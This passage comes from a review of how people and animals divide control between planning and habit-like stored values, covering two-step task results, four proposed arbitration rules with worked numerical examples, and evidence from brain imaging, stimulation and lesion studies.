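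There is less support for the stronger claim that model-free influence vanishes once people understand the game. When another group gave the magic-carpet story to 59 people, compared with 24 and 21 in the original groups, the players' choices again looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free control. Excluding everyone who failed a question about the rules did not meaningfully change this result. The same researchers also tested a group that always saw each option in the same place, so each symbol always required the same key press. Reward had a somewhat larger effect on these players' choices, as expected if part of the effect comes from learned links between a stimulus and a movement.

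*Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) found that people can know how the task works without using that knowledge to plan their choices. Misunderstanding the task therefore can't explain every player who looks model-free.

A purely model-free learner can also be mistaken for a planner. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, simulated model-free agents on a version where one screen paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The agents produced the pattern that researchers normally read as planning. One first choice was better than the other, and the agents learned to repeat it. When they won after a common transition or lost after a rare one, they had usually just made that better choice, so they tended to repeat their choice after the same trials as a planner would. The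 usual difference between the two kinds of learner returned when both screens paid out 50% of the time. It also returned when the analysis included the agent's previous choice and the screen it reached. Researchers who alter the task therefore need to simulate both learners on the new version before they interpret the choices.

### Is the model-free part really model-free?

Even people who understand the task perfectly may repeat rewarded choices without relying on stored values. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, point out that someone who remembers only the last trial, staying after a win and switching after a loss, is hard to distinguish from a model-free learner. An analysis that allows only two strategies has to describe this person as a mix of the two.

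Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this idea on a task that involves no planning over two steps. Players see pictures one at a time and learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with each. Each block has two to six pictures. Working memory can easily hold two pictures but not six, so the effects of any slower learning process should be visible in blocks of six.

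The analysis focused on mistakes. If key 2 is correct for a picture, keys 1 and 3 are both wrong, and a model-free learner should learn to avoid whichever wrong key it has pressed more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the avoidance disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that many, and in two data sets, people late in learning favoured the mistake they had already made more often.

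Across seven data sets with 594 people, the best explanation combined a fast, forgetful working memory that learns from feedback with a slow process that strengthens whatever the person just did, right or wrong. The slow process closely resembles the value-free habit that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed. By itself it never learns which action is best, but in simulations working memory steered early choices towards the good option, the slow process strengthened those choices as they were repeated, and the resulting behaviour looked much like model-free learning.

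One objection is that feedback in most of these data sets was always reliable, which may give people little reason to average rewards over time. But Collins found the same result in the one data set with unreliable feedback, which came from 34 people. Still, Collins accepts that stored values might contribute under other designs. A model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted worse overall.

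Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, including Daw, question the running average itself in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026). Their task was again simpler than the two-step task. 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. The researchers began with the best conventional learning model they could build, then replaced its parts with small neural networks to see which constraint limited the accuracy of its predictions.

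| Model | Choices predicted in new participants |
|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, any update rule | 60.8% |
| Update can also depend on the other options' values | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | 68.3% |

Guessing would score 25%. A more flexible update rule barely raised the score, whereas a richer memory raised it to match the unconstrained network. One pattern in the data shows why. Suppose an option last gave 60 points. Its running average is higher if it gave 80 the time before than if it gave 40, but people were more likely to stay with it if it had risen from 40, as if they expected the improvement to continue. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes related evidence from a four-option task of the same kind, in which people seemed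 to replace a chosen option's value with its latest reward instead of moving the old value towards it.

Neither Collins nor Eckstein and colleagues tested planning, so their results bear only on the model-free side of the two-step task. The effect of reward that researchers treat as the mark of model-free control could come from working memory, repetition or a more detailed record of past rewards. Defenders of the model-free account can point to the signals that Ding and colleagues found in people of every strategy, and to striatal neurons in monkeys whose activity resembles prediction errors. Those findings make it likely that brains compute something close to model-free values, but they don't show how much those values influence a given person's choices.

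### What a fitted w measures

A fitted w measures how much a player's first choices depend on reward alone versus reward together with the transition. It is an average over a session, and fitting it assumes that the player mixes exactly these two strategies and understands the game. When these assumptions hold, researchers can recover w fairly well. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, simulated players with known weights and found that the fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the true ones. Every simulated player followed the model, so this check doesn't test how well the fit works for real players who don't.

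An intermediate estimate of w cannot distinguish a weighted mixture from a winner-takes-all scheme. Someone who blends planned and stored values on every trial could have a similar estimate to someone who plans on some trials and follows stored values on the rest. The estimate is therefore not the share of trials on which a person plans.

A low w is also weak evidence that a person cannot plan. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex planned poorly in a four-in-a-row game. On the two-step task, neither they nor the healthy volunteers showed any sign of planning, so that task alone would not have revealed the impairment.

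Daw and colleagues held w constant because they expected the drifting rewards to keep the balance roughly steady, and Miranda and colleagues held it constant within each session, so neither study tested what sets it. To learn about arbitration from w, a researcher has to change something about the situation, such as the stakes, and see whether w shifts in the same people under the same instructions. A misunderstanding of the game is less likely to explain such a shift, because it should affect both conditions alike.

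## What rule decides which controller wins?

Theorists have proposed four main rules for how an agent divides control between planning and stored values. An agent could follow the controller whose values are less uncertain, or the one whose recent predictions have been more accurate. It could plan only when better information is worth the time, or only when planning earns enough extra reward to justify the effort. The rules often lead to the same choice of controller, so experimenters have to look for situations in which their choices would differ.

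### Why keep two controllers?

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need stored values, because it could always calculate the best action from everything it knew about the task. Daw, Niv and Dayan argued in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that a brain cannot do this calculation. Planning and stored values are two ways of approximating it, and they go wrong in different circumstances.

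Planning makes good use of experience. A rat that plans can raise its estimate of every route to the end of a corridor as soon as it finds food there. A model-free learner updates the value of each step from the value of the next, so the effect of the food moves back only one step per run. Suppose the corridor has three steps, all values start at 0, the food is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first run raises the value of the last step to 0.2, and the second raises the value of the middle step to 0.04. The value of the first step doesn't change until the third run, when it rises to 0.008.

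The disadvantage of planning is that a long search at the moment of choice takes time and usually has to skip some branches. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, add that planning uses working memory and energy, and that people can hardly deliberate about two things at once. For example, a taxi driver carries out many habits at the same time while planning a single route.

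### Follow the less uncertain value

Under Daw, Niv and Dayan's uncertainty rule, each controller produces an estimate of an action's value and a posterior variance, which measures how widely the plausible values spread given the evidence so far. The controller with the smaller variance sets the value:

Q = planned value, if the planned variance is smaller than the stored variance

Q = stored value, otherwise

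The agent compares the controllers separately for each action, so it might use a planned value for pressing a lever and a stored value for walking away. A softmax then turns the winning values into choices. Averaging the two values, with more weight on the more certain controller's, would also fit the theory.

Variance here measures how uncertain the agent is about an action's value, not how random the outcomes are. An agent that knows a lever pays out on exactly half of all presses can't predict the next press, but it has no uncertainty about the lever's value.

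Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that has to press a lever and then enter a food tray. Both controllers' estimates began equally uncertain. The planner's estimates became more certain first because each new observation immediately affected its estimates for both actions, whereas information about the food affected the other controller's stored value for pressing the lever only through its stored value for entering the tray.

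With more training, both variances levelled off above zero. The simulated agent assumed that the task might change, so it gradually discounted old observations and never became certain. The simulation also gave the planner noise that built up with each step of its search, to represent the mistakes caused by short cuts in real searches.

The noise matters more for actions far from the reward because each step of search adds to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after long training ignorance adds 0.004 to the planner's variance, each step of search adds 0.003, and the stored values have a variance of 0.008. Evaluating the tray takes one step, which gives the planner a variance of 0.007, so the planner sets the value. Evaluating the lever takes two steps, which gives the planner a variance of 0.010, so the stored value wins. Early in training, when the stored variance might be 0.03, the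 planner wins for both actions.

When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, it had less experience with each action, so the stored values stayed uncertain and the planner kept control even of the lever press. The rule therefore reproduces the main devaluation results, in which overtraining makes a single distant action habitual but has less effect on actions near the reward or on a choice between two foods.

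Daw and colleagues built the model to explain those results, so the match is not an independent test. The evidence about actions near the reward was also weak, because in the experiment they relied on, the effect was significant only when they pooled several groups of rats. The switch to stored values for the lever depends on the search noise, whose size they had to assume.

The uncertainty rule makes a risky prediction. In some experiments, rats cut back on the action that earns a devalued food only after tasting the food. Most researchers think the goal-directed system learns the food's new value from the taste. Under the uncertainty rule, the taste could instead reduce the goal-directed system's uncertainty, so that it takes over from the habit system. If so, rats with a disabled habit system should cut back without tasting the food first.

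### Follow the controller that has been predicting well

Tracking a full distribution for every value is a lot of work. In 2014, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed a cheaper substitute, reliability, which depends on the size of each controller's recent prediction errors. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, describe the calculation. For the model-free controller, the agent keeps a running estimate, Ω, of how large its reward prediction errors have been, ignoring their sign:

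Ω ← Ω + η(|reward prediction error| − Ω)

The rate η sets how quickly old errors fade. If Ω is 0.1 and η is 0.2, an error of −0.6 raises Ω to 0.2. The model-free controller is most reliable when Ω is zero. To judge the planner's reliability, the agent uses a Bayesian estimate of recent state prediction errors and treats any error below a threshold as zero.

These reliabilities do not set the weight directly. They set the speed at which control moves from one controller to the other. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, give the equations, written here with P for the probability of model-based control:

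dP/dt = u(1 − P) − vP

u = A / (1 + exp(Bx))

Here u is the rate at which control moves towards planning, v is the rate at which it moves towards stored values, and x is the reliability of the model-free controller. A sets the maximum of u, and B sets how steeply u falls as x rises. The rate v depends in the same way on the planner's reliability, so control shifts away from whichever controller has been making large errors. If u and v stay constant for a while, P settles at u / (u + v).

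If A = 1 and B = 3 for both rates, and both controllers have a reliability of 0.8, then u and v are both 0.083 and P is 0.5. If the task then becomes erratic and the planner's reliability drops to 0.2, v rises to 0.354. Treating each trial as one unit of time, P falls to 0.36 after one trial and 0.29 after two, and eventually settles at 0.19. An experimenter can use this delay to test the rule, by looking for the weight lagging behind a change in the task.

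P is then the weight w used to mix planned and stored values. Wang and colleagues also include a fixed bias towards model-free control when the two controllers are equally reliable. They justify this bias on the grounds that habits grow with training. Kool and colleagues instead treat it as an allowance for the effort of planning, which would make effort a constant term in the reliability rule.

Reliability depends on the size of errors, so it doesn't distinguish errors caused by ignorance from errors caused by chance. For the lever that gives a reward of 1 on half of all presses and 0 on the rest, a stored value of 0.5 is exactly right, yet every press produces an error of 0.5 in one direction or the other. The uncertainty rule would treat this value as well known, but the reliability rule would keep penalizing it. The same applies to planning in a task with random transitions.

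### Plan when the information is worth the time

Both of these models assume that the planner runs on every trial, so they save no planning time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray's rule settles the matter before planning starts. For each action, the agent plans if

value of perfect information > average reward per second × planning time

The right-hand side is an opportunity cost, the reward that the agent could have collected while it was thinking. The left-hand side is the expected benefit of knowing an action's true value. This knowledge helps only if it changes the choice, either because the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the one that looked best.

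Suppose an agent has stored values of 5 for action A and 4 for action B, each with a standard deviation of 2. Learning A's true value would help only if it were below 4, and learning B's would help only if it were above 5. To find the value of information, the agent multiplies each possible gain by its probability and adds up the results. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread there is a short formula, in which d is the gap between the two values and σ is the standard deviation:

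value of information = σ[φ(d/σ) − (d/σ)Φ(−d/σ)]

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. With d = 1 and σ = 2, this gives 2 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 0.40 for each action. If rewards have been arriving at 0.3 per second and planning takes 2 seconds per action, the cost is 0.6. The agent acts on its stored values.

If the standard deviation is 4, the value of information rises to 4 × (0.387 − 0.25 × 0.401), or about 1.15, and the agent plans. It would also plan at the original standard deviation of 2 if rewards slowed to 0.1 per second, because it would then forgo only 0.2 in reward while planning.

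The gap between the stored values matters too. If both were 5, the value of information would be about 0.80 and the agent would plan, even with the same uncertainty about each value. Keramati and colleagues derive a test from this, in which an animal gets long training with two actions that earn different foods, one much better than the other. Their rule predicts that choice becomes habitual, because the stored values clearly differ, while the uncertainty rule predicts that it stays goal-directed. For two foods of equal value, both rules predict goal-directed choice, and an earlier experiment found this in rats. When Keramati and colleagues published their model, they knew of no test with unequal foods.

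In a second test, experimenters would put a lightly trained rat directly into the rewarded arm of a maze a few times, with food arriving at random or not at all. The planner would become less certain about the arm, but the habit of turning that way at the junction would get no new training. Under the speed–accuracy rule, the agent decides whether to plan using only stored values, past rewards and past planning times, so Keramati and colleagues predict that the rat will stay goal-directed. They say that a switch to habit would prove their model wrong. The uncertainty rule allows such a switch.

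The best evidence for this rule comes from reaction times. Rats learning a maze often pause at a junction and look back and forth between the arms, but do this less with practice. In one study, people learning which response each symbol called for took longer to start responding while they were working out the rule, and again after the rule reversed, but their movements took the same time throughout. The model reproduces this pattern because the agent stops planning once its stored values are precise and far apart. In a simulated lever task, planning time reached zero after about 100 trials.

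However, slow responses don't prove that someone is planning, because a model-free learner might also hesitate between two similar values. Keramati and colleagues argue that such hesitation can't explain the behavior of people who hear the rules in advance. These people perform well from the start, before they could have learned any stored values, and respond more slowly when there are more options. The model still fits imperfectly, because its reaction time rises linearly with the number of options, whereas people's reaction time rises logarithmically.

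The rule also assumes that planning yields perfect information. An agent new to a task, with poor stored values and no working model, would compute a high value of information and waste time deliberating. Keramati and colleagues accept this but argue that the waste is brief, because animals learn a model quickly and often know much of it from looking around.

### Plan when planning pays

Kool and colleagues propose that people learn how much reward each controller earns in a given task, and charge planning an additional cost for effort. One way to write the rule is that an agent should plan more when

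stakes × (average reward from planning − average reward from stored values) > cost of planning

If planning earns 0.1 points more per trial but its effort is as undesirable as losing 0.3 points, it is not worthwhile at normal stakes. When the stakes are five times higher, planning earns 0.5 points more, which outweighs the effort. If planning earns nothing extra, higher stakes will not justify it.

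In simulations of 1,000 agents playing the original two-step task, agents that planned more did not earn more reward. Among 197 people, the correlation between planning and reward was also close to zero (r = 0.10). Planning helps little in this task because the win-or-nothing outcomes give too little information about which option is currently best, and because the first choice has only a limited effect on the result.

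Kool and colleagues therefore designed a version in which planning helps. Each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. Each planet gives the player a number of points that drifts over time. A player who has just earned 8 points on the second planet might next see the other pair of ships. A planner knows which of them goes to the second planet. A model-free learner credits the 8 points only to the ship it took, so the result teaches it nothing about this pair. In this version, people who planned more earned more (r = 0.55 among 184 people).

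*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports two experiments, one with each task, in which the researchers told players at the start of each trial whether it carried normal stakes or five times the normal points. In the spaceship task, the supplement gives a median weight on planning of 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes, from a model that allowed every parameter to change with the stakes. The difference was reliable (p = 0.002). In the original task, the weight did not differ reliably (p = 0.63), although players followed their estimated values more consistently at high stakes, so they had noticed the cue.

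If people simply planned more whenever there was more to win, higher stakes would have increased planning in both tasks. The difference between the tasks is the main evidence that people consider whether planning increases their reward. This evidence is stronger than a null result in one task alone, because the effect of stakes differed significantly between the experiments (p = 0.014). But the estimates for the original task were very imprecise. At low stakes, the middle half of players had planning weights ranging from 0 to 0.83, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

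The uncertainty and reliability rules don't explain the effect of stakes, because multiplying all the points by five does not change which controller is more accurate. Kool and colleagues say that the speed–accuracy rule can't immediately explain it either, but that depends on how the stakes enter the calculation. In the worked case, an agent that multiplied its stored values and their standard deviations by five for one trial would get a value of information of 1.98. If half of all trials paid five times as much, the average reward rate would triple and the reward forgone during planning would be 1.8, so the agent would plan on high-stakes trials only. It would do the same in the original two-step task, because the rule is based on the assumption that planning gives the right answer. It is therefore harder to explain with the speed–accuracy rule why stakes had no effect in that task than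 why they had one in the spaceship task.

### The same decision under the other rules

For the agent with stored values of 5 and 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the speed–accuracy rule needed only the reward rate and the planning time to choose a controller. The other rules require different information.

| Rule | Further information needed | When the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The variance of the planner's estimates | When that variance is below 4, the square of the stored values' standard deviation |
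| Reliability | Recent reward and state prediction errors | More as reward errors grow and state errors shrink |
| Cost–benefit | What each controller has earned in this task, the stakes and the cost of planning | When the extra reward exceeds the cost |

If the planner's estimates have a variance of 3, the uncertainty rule selects planning, while the speed–accuracy rule selects habit because planning would take too long. Doubling the planning time would change neither result, but halving it would reduce the time penalty to 0.3, and both rules would select planning. An experimenter can therefore learn more by changing one of these quantities and holding the others fixed than by checking which rule describes ordinary behaviour.

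### Changing uncertainty and complexity together

Kim and colleagues varied two features of a task in the same 24 people. On each trial, the player made two choices to reach a silver, red or blue token. The screen showed what each token was worth on that trial, so a planner could immediately head for the most valuable one. In some short blocks, a choice led to one destination 90% of the time, and in others its two possible destinations were equally likely. The second choice offered either two options or four.

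On average, people planned more when there were four options, although Kim and colleagues had expected them to plan less because the search would become too demanding. Unpredictable transitions pushed people towards stored values and largely cancelled the effect of the extra options. The researchers conclude that people respond to a harder problem by planning more, but fall back on model-free control when the transitions are also too erratic for planning to work.

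To find out how complexity enters the rule, researchers compared 117 versions of the reliability model. The best version, by a clear margin, doubled u, the rate of movement towards planning, when there were four options. The original model, which has no term for complexity, predicted people's choices less well, so the size of recent errors is apparently not the only variable that matters.

The winning equation fits the second part of their conclusion less well. With the invented numbers from earlier, doubling u raises P from 0.50 to 0.67 when the planner is reliable, and from 0.19 to 0.32 when it isn't. Extra options increase planning less in an erratic task, but they still increase it for any fixed reliabilities. For planning to decrease, the planner's reliability would have to drop further.

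The experiment also doesn't single out one rule. The uncertainty rule predicts more planning with more options, because each stored value is then based on fewer observations, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the extra options made model-free learning harder. The cost–benefit rule can explain the effect of unpredictable transitions, since planning a route yields less reward when half of all choices don't lead where intended. The study does show that the balance shifts within the same person from one block to the next, which a single w for the whole session would hide.

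Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with pain. Fifteen volunteers made pairs of choices to avoid electric shocks. They relied more on planning when the safe outcome changed from trial to trial, and more on stored values when it stayed the same. The balance between the two also shifted more with uncertainty than it had in the 2014 study, where people played for money. But these were separate experiments, one of them in a scanner, so pain may not explain the difference.

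### Learning how much to plan

The cost–benefit rule implies that people can learn from experience whether planning is worthwhile. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested this on 140 students with the spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, the pair of ships stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group, and switched to the other pair 80% of the time for the other group. A player can do well by repeating whatever just worked when the pair usually stays the same, but gains more from knowing which ships share a destination when it usually switches.

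Simulations confirmed a small difference between the conditions. Agents that planned more earned slightly more in the alternating condition (r = 0.17), but planning had no clear relationship with earnings in the repeating condition (r = 0.04). Nobody told the students about the pattern, and they received no bonus for scoring well.

Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair repeated half the time. The students who had seen more alternation relied more on planning (d = 0.4, a small to medium difference). The second phase was the same for everyone, so the researchers could attribute the difference to something the students had carried over from the first.

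Held and colleagues interpret the result as a learned cost–benefit judgement, but the reliability rule could also produce part of it. When pairs alternate, the planets' rewards have usually drifted for longer by the time a model-free learner returns to a ship. Its predictions should therefore be worse, and under the reliability rule large errors favour planning. A group difference produced by a running estimate of recent errors would fade during the second phase, while one produced by a learned judgement about the game could last. Checking whether the groups converged over those 125 trials would help distinguish the two explanations.

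### Stress and competing demands

People plan less when they are doing another task at the same time. In one study that Kool and colleagues review, players of the two-step task sometimes had to remember two numbers and their sizes during a trial. On those trials they showed almost no sign of planning and relied heavily on the model-free strategy. Stress also shifts people towards model-free control, but this shift is smaller in people with a larger working memory.

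These effects show that planning depends on limited mental resources, but they are weaker evidence about how people arbitrate. A busy person may judge that planning isn't worth the effort, as the cost–benefit rule suggests, or may produce a noisier plan that loses under the uncertainty rule. But the person may also fail to finish planning, so that stored values determine the choice by default. The effect of stakes is more informative about arbitration, because the larger reward didn't change the players' ability to plan.

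### What arbitration costs

An arbitrator saves effort only if it uses less effort than the planning it prevents. In the worked case, planning would lose 0.6 in reward and gain about 0.40, so skipping it saves about 0.20 per action. At a reward rate of 0.3 per second, an arbitrator that took 0.7 seconds to decide would forgo 0.21, and the agent would have done slightly better to plan without arbitration.

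Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) point out in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration process*, an earlier version of the token study, that estimating the gain from planning might itself require planning. If the agent then needed another process to decide whether that estimate was worth making, the same problem would arise for that process, creating a risk of regress.

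The simplest form of the uncertainty rule can't prevent any planning, because the agent has to finish the search before it can compare the two variances. Daw and colleagues mention a variant that compares uncertainties at each step and stops when searching further isn't worth the effort. The reliability rule replaces the full distributions with running error estimates, which take much less computation. But Kim and colleagues' model still computes planned values throughout, though they suspect that outside the laboratory the planner would eventually stop running.

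Keramati and colleagues address the regress by having the agent calculate the value of information from stored means and variances, using a short formula and no planning. Updating those variances is computationally intensive, but it happens after the choice and so does not delay the response. Kool and colleagues consider even this calculation too demanding for a process meant to avoid mental effort.

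An alternative to choosing between controllers is choosing how far to plan. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* proposes that people simulate the first k steps and then use a stored value for everything beyond them. Setting k to zero gives pure habit, and larger values give more accurate but slower decisions. Something still has to set k, so the arbitration problem remains in a different form.

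Kool and colleagues suggest that the arbitrator could itself be model-free. The agent would store one value for planning and one for relying on habit, and update each according to the rewards and effort that followed. Consulting those values takes a single look-up, which would stop the regress of deciding how to decide. But such an arbitrator would adapt slowly, for the same reason that habits do. It would need many trials to learn that planning was no longer worth the effort, and in an unfamiliar task it would have to start with a guess based on earlier tasks.

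## Where in the brain is control allocated, and is there a separate arbitrator?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has a separate arbitrator. One hypothesis is that a dedicated region monitors the controllers and sets how much influence each has. The alternative is that the controllers' signals meet in the circuits that select actions, where the stronger or earlier signal suppresses the others. Either arrangement could produce the shifts between planning and relying on stored values that experimenters see in behaviour, so distinguishing them requires neural evidence.

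### Reliability signals in the prefrontal cortex

The main evidence for an arbitrator began with the experiment in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), where Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty introduced the reliability rule. *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, a news article from Caltech, the researchers' university, describes the game volunteers played in the scanner. They moved through on-screen rooms, turning left or right twice, and kept only the coins in the last room. Each round began with a message about which colours of coin were worth money. Players could plan a route to a colour when it was the only one that counted, while rounds in which every colour counted favoured habit. The researchers also varied the chance that a turn led to a particular room.

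Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex tracked the reliability of the controllers. The inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, which other researchers call the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, is on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. The frontopolar cortex is at the front tip of the brain.

Kim and colleagues found the same signals in the inferior lateral region when they scanned 22 of the people who played their token game. Activity there tracked the reliability of both controllers, and most strongly the higher of the two. The two reliabilities were only weakly correlated (below 0.3 on average), so the link between activity and one reliability did not simply reflect its link with the other. The reliability signals were weaker on trials with four options than on trials with two. At the locations identified in 2014, the version of the model that included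 the number of options fitted brain activity better than the original in most of the volume examined.

The brain could not choose a controller from the higher of the two reliabilities alone. If the planner has a reliability of 0.8 and the model-free controller 0.3, the higher value is 0.8, and it is still 0.8 if the two values are swapped. An arbitrator would therefore also need the separate reliabilities, which the region does seem to encode. But a signal that tracks the higher reliability could also reflect a person's confidence in whatever strategy they are using.

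The 2014 scans also suggest how an arbitrator might act. The proposed arbitrator's connectivity with the rear of the putamen, which had been active when the model-free controller should have been calculating values, changed depending on which controller was more reliable. The researchers found no such change between the arbitrator and the planning regions. O'Doherty suggests that habit may be the default, and that the arbitrator allows planning by inhibiting habit. This connectivity is a statistical relationship between two regions' activity, so it doesn't show that one inhibits the other.

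If there is such a brake, it may act after the brain has calculated the stored values, since Ding and colleagues found signals for these values even in people whose choices did not reflect them.

### One arbitrator for many contests?

A general arbitrator should also be active when people weigh other kinds of guidance. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) asked 48 volunteers to predict whether a blue or a green card would come up. The volunteers could rely on the cards they had already seen or on video advice from a better-informed person, which was helpful in some phases and misleading in others. They then wagered one to ten points on their prediction.

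The researchers calculated the weight on advice by dividing its precision (the inverse of uncertainty) by the total precision of both predictions. If the prediction from advice has a precision of 3 and the prediction from past cards has a precision of 1, advice gets a weight of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Their model also included a fixed bias for each person, which on average favoured the advice.

In the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, activity that tracked this weighting overlapped with the region from the 2014 study, but such activity also appeared in more than a dozen other areas, including the visual cortex and the cerebellum. The overlapping region's activity followed the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable in the planning task, but rose as the weight shifted towards advice in the card game. One region could produce both signals, but the shared location does not show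 that it performs the same calculation in both tasks.

Controlling for the size of the wager partly tests whether these signals only reflect confidence. Ventrolateral activity still depended on which source of information was stable, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of it.

*Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* links the same region to a third competition, between gradual learning and learning from a single event. Drawing on such results, O'Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, propose that the brain works like a mixture of experts. Several systems produce candidate strategies, and the brain gives more influence to systems whose predictions have been more reliable, while favouring simpler systems over more demanding ones. They suggest that a single mechanism might manage many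 systems at once. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* extends the idea to "nonexperts", such as a tendency to favour one action regardless of its reward. These could gain influence when saving time and energy matters more than accuracy.

The proposal would explain why one region appears in so many studies of arbitration. But the tasks in these studies also share other demands, such as handling uncertainty and tracking changing rules, and a region that did those things would also be active in all of them.

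### Damage to a controller and damage to an arbitrator

Brain stimulation can show whether a region affects the balance of control. Showing that the region is an arbitrator is harder, because weakening the planner also reduces the planner's influence on behaviour. Disrupting an arbitrator should have different effects from disrupting the planner when experimenters test the controllers separately, and when they change which controller the situation favours.

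| Damaged part | Each controller tested alone | Situation that favours planning | Situation that favours stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Planning is worse | Too little planning | Little change |
| Arbitrator | Both are normal | Too little planning | Too much planning |

The table assumes that a damaged arbitrator no longer adjusts the weight to the situation. If the weight instead became stuck at a low value for planning, only the separate tests would distinguish this from a damaged planner.

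Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, used magnetic pulses that dampen cortical activity for at least 20 minutes. In three sessions, 25 people played the two-step task after receiving pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe), the same area on the left, or the top of the head as a control. Stimulating the right side reduced planning compared with the control site (p = 0.01) and had no significant effect on model-free control. The difference between the right and left sides was not significant (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that only the right side matters. After stimulation of the left side, people with a larger working memory relied relatively more on planning (r = 0.53).

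This looks more like damage to the planner than to an arbitrator. Kim and colleagues found state prediction errors, which train the planner's model, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* also reports them there, in scans of 28 people. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses made the planner's predictions less certain. An intact arbitrator that followed the uncertainty rule would then correctly give the planner less weight.

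A later study, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues, 2014), tested whether stimulation could strengthen planning instead. Its 22 participants played the two-step task once while receiving a weak electric current meant to excite the right dorsolateral region and once with sham stimulation, and neither they nor the experimenter knew which session was which. The current had no detectable effect on planning or on model-free control. The researchers estimated at least a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, so they could easily have missed one. The result doesn't contradict the magnetic stimulation study, because disrupting a region can impair planning even if exciting it brings no improvement.

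In *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Weissengruber and colleagues (2019) targeted the proposed arbitrator by applying excitatory and inhibitory currents over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, where earlier scans had found signals for the reliability of both controllers. The two currents shifted the balance between planning and model-free control in opposite directions and changed how often the dominant controller switched. Both effects depended on whether the situation favoured planning or stored values.

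A stronger or weaker planner could explain a shift in the balance. It is less obvious why it would change how often control switches, although a planner close to taking control might gain and lose it more often. The location is also uncertain because this kind of stimulation is imprecise. In the 2014 experiment, for example, each electrode's sponge measured 7.5 by 6 centimetres. The 2019 study is the most direct human evidence for a prefrontal arbitrator, but it does not rule out an effect on one of the controllers.

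The results of an experiment on macaques are closer to the arbitrator row of the table. In *A frontopolar-temporal circuit determines the impact of social information*, researchers used ultrasound to disrupt part of the frontopolar cortex. The animals then failed to follow social information when it was reliable and became more likely to follow it when it was unreliable. If the ultrasound had only weakened the social information, they should have used it less in both cases. The monkeys were weighing two kinds of information, so the result may not extend to competition between planning and stored values.

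### Monkeys with amygdala and striatal lesions

Woo and colleagues compared damage to a controller with what may be damage to arbitration. They reanalysed choices by monkeys with lesions on both sides of the brain, in either the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, or the ventral striatum. Both competing controllers learned from reward. A stimulus-based controller credits a reward to the picture the monkey chose, and an action-based one credits it to the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes to choose.

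Each block of 80 trials introduced two new pictures, which appeared at random on the left or right. The better choice was rewarded on 80%, 70% or 60% of trials and the worse one on 20%, 30% or 40%, respectively. These reward rates swapped without warning between trials 30 and 50. In an easier task, reward always depended on the picture. In a harder one, it depended on the picture in some blocks and on the side in others, and the monkeys had to find out which.

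A simple loss of stimulus-based learning, in this case learning about pictures, cannot explain the effects of amygdala lesions. Monkeys with these lesions did worse than monkeys with striatal lesions in the easier task, which alone would suggest that the amygdala is more important for learning about pictures. But they did better than the striatal group in the picture blocks of the harder task, where that learning mattered just as much. They also did worse than healthy monkeys in the side blocks, which did not require learning about pictures.

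The researchers then fitted a model in which the weight on the stimulus-based controller changed from trial to trial. In the harder task, this weight rose in picture blocks and fell in side blocks, as it should, for both healthy monkeys and those with striatal lesions. For monkeys with amygdala lesions, it rose in both kinds of block.

Woo and colleagues also measured how quickly the weight moved towards each controller and took the difference. In the table, a positive number means the weight moved faster towards the stimulus-based controller. The group sizes shown are for the harder task. The easier task used the same numbers of lesioned monkeys but only four healthy ones.

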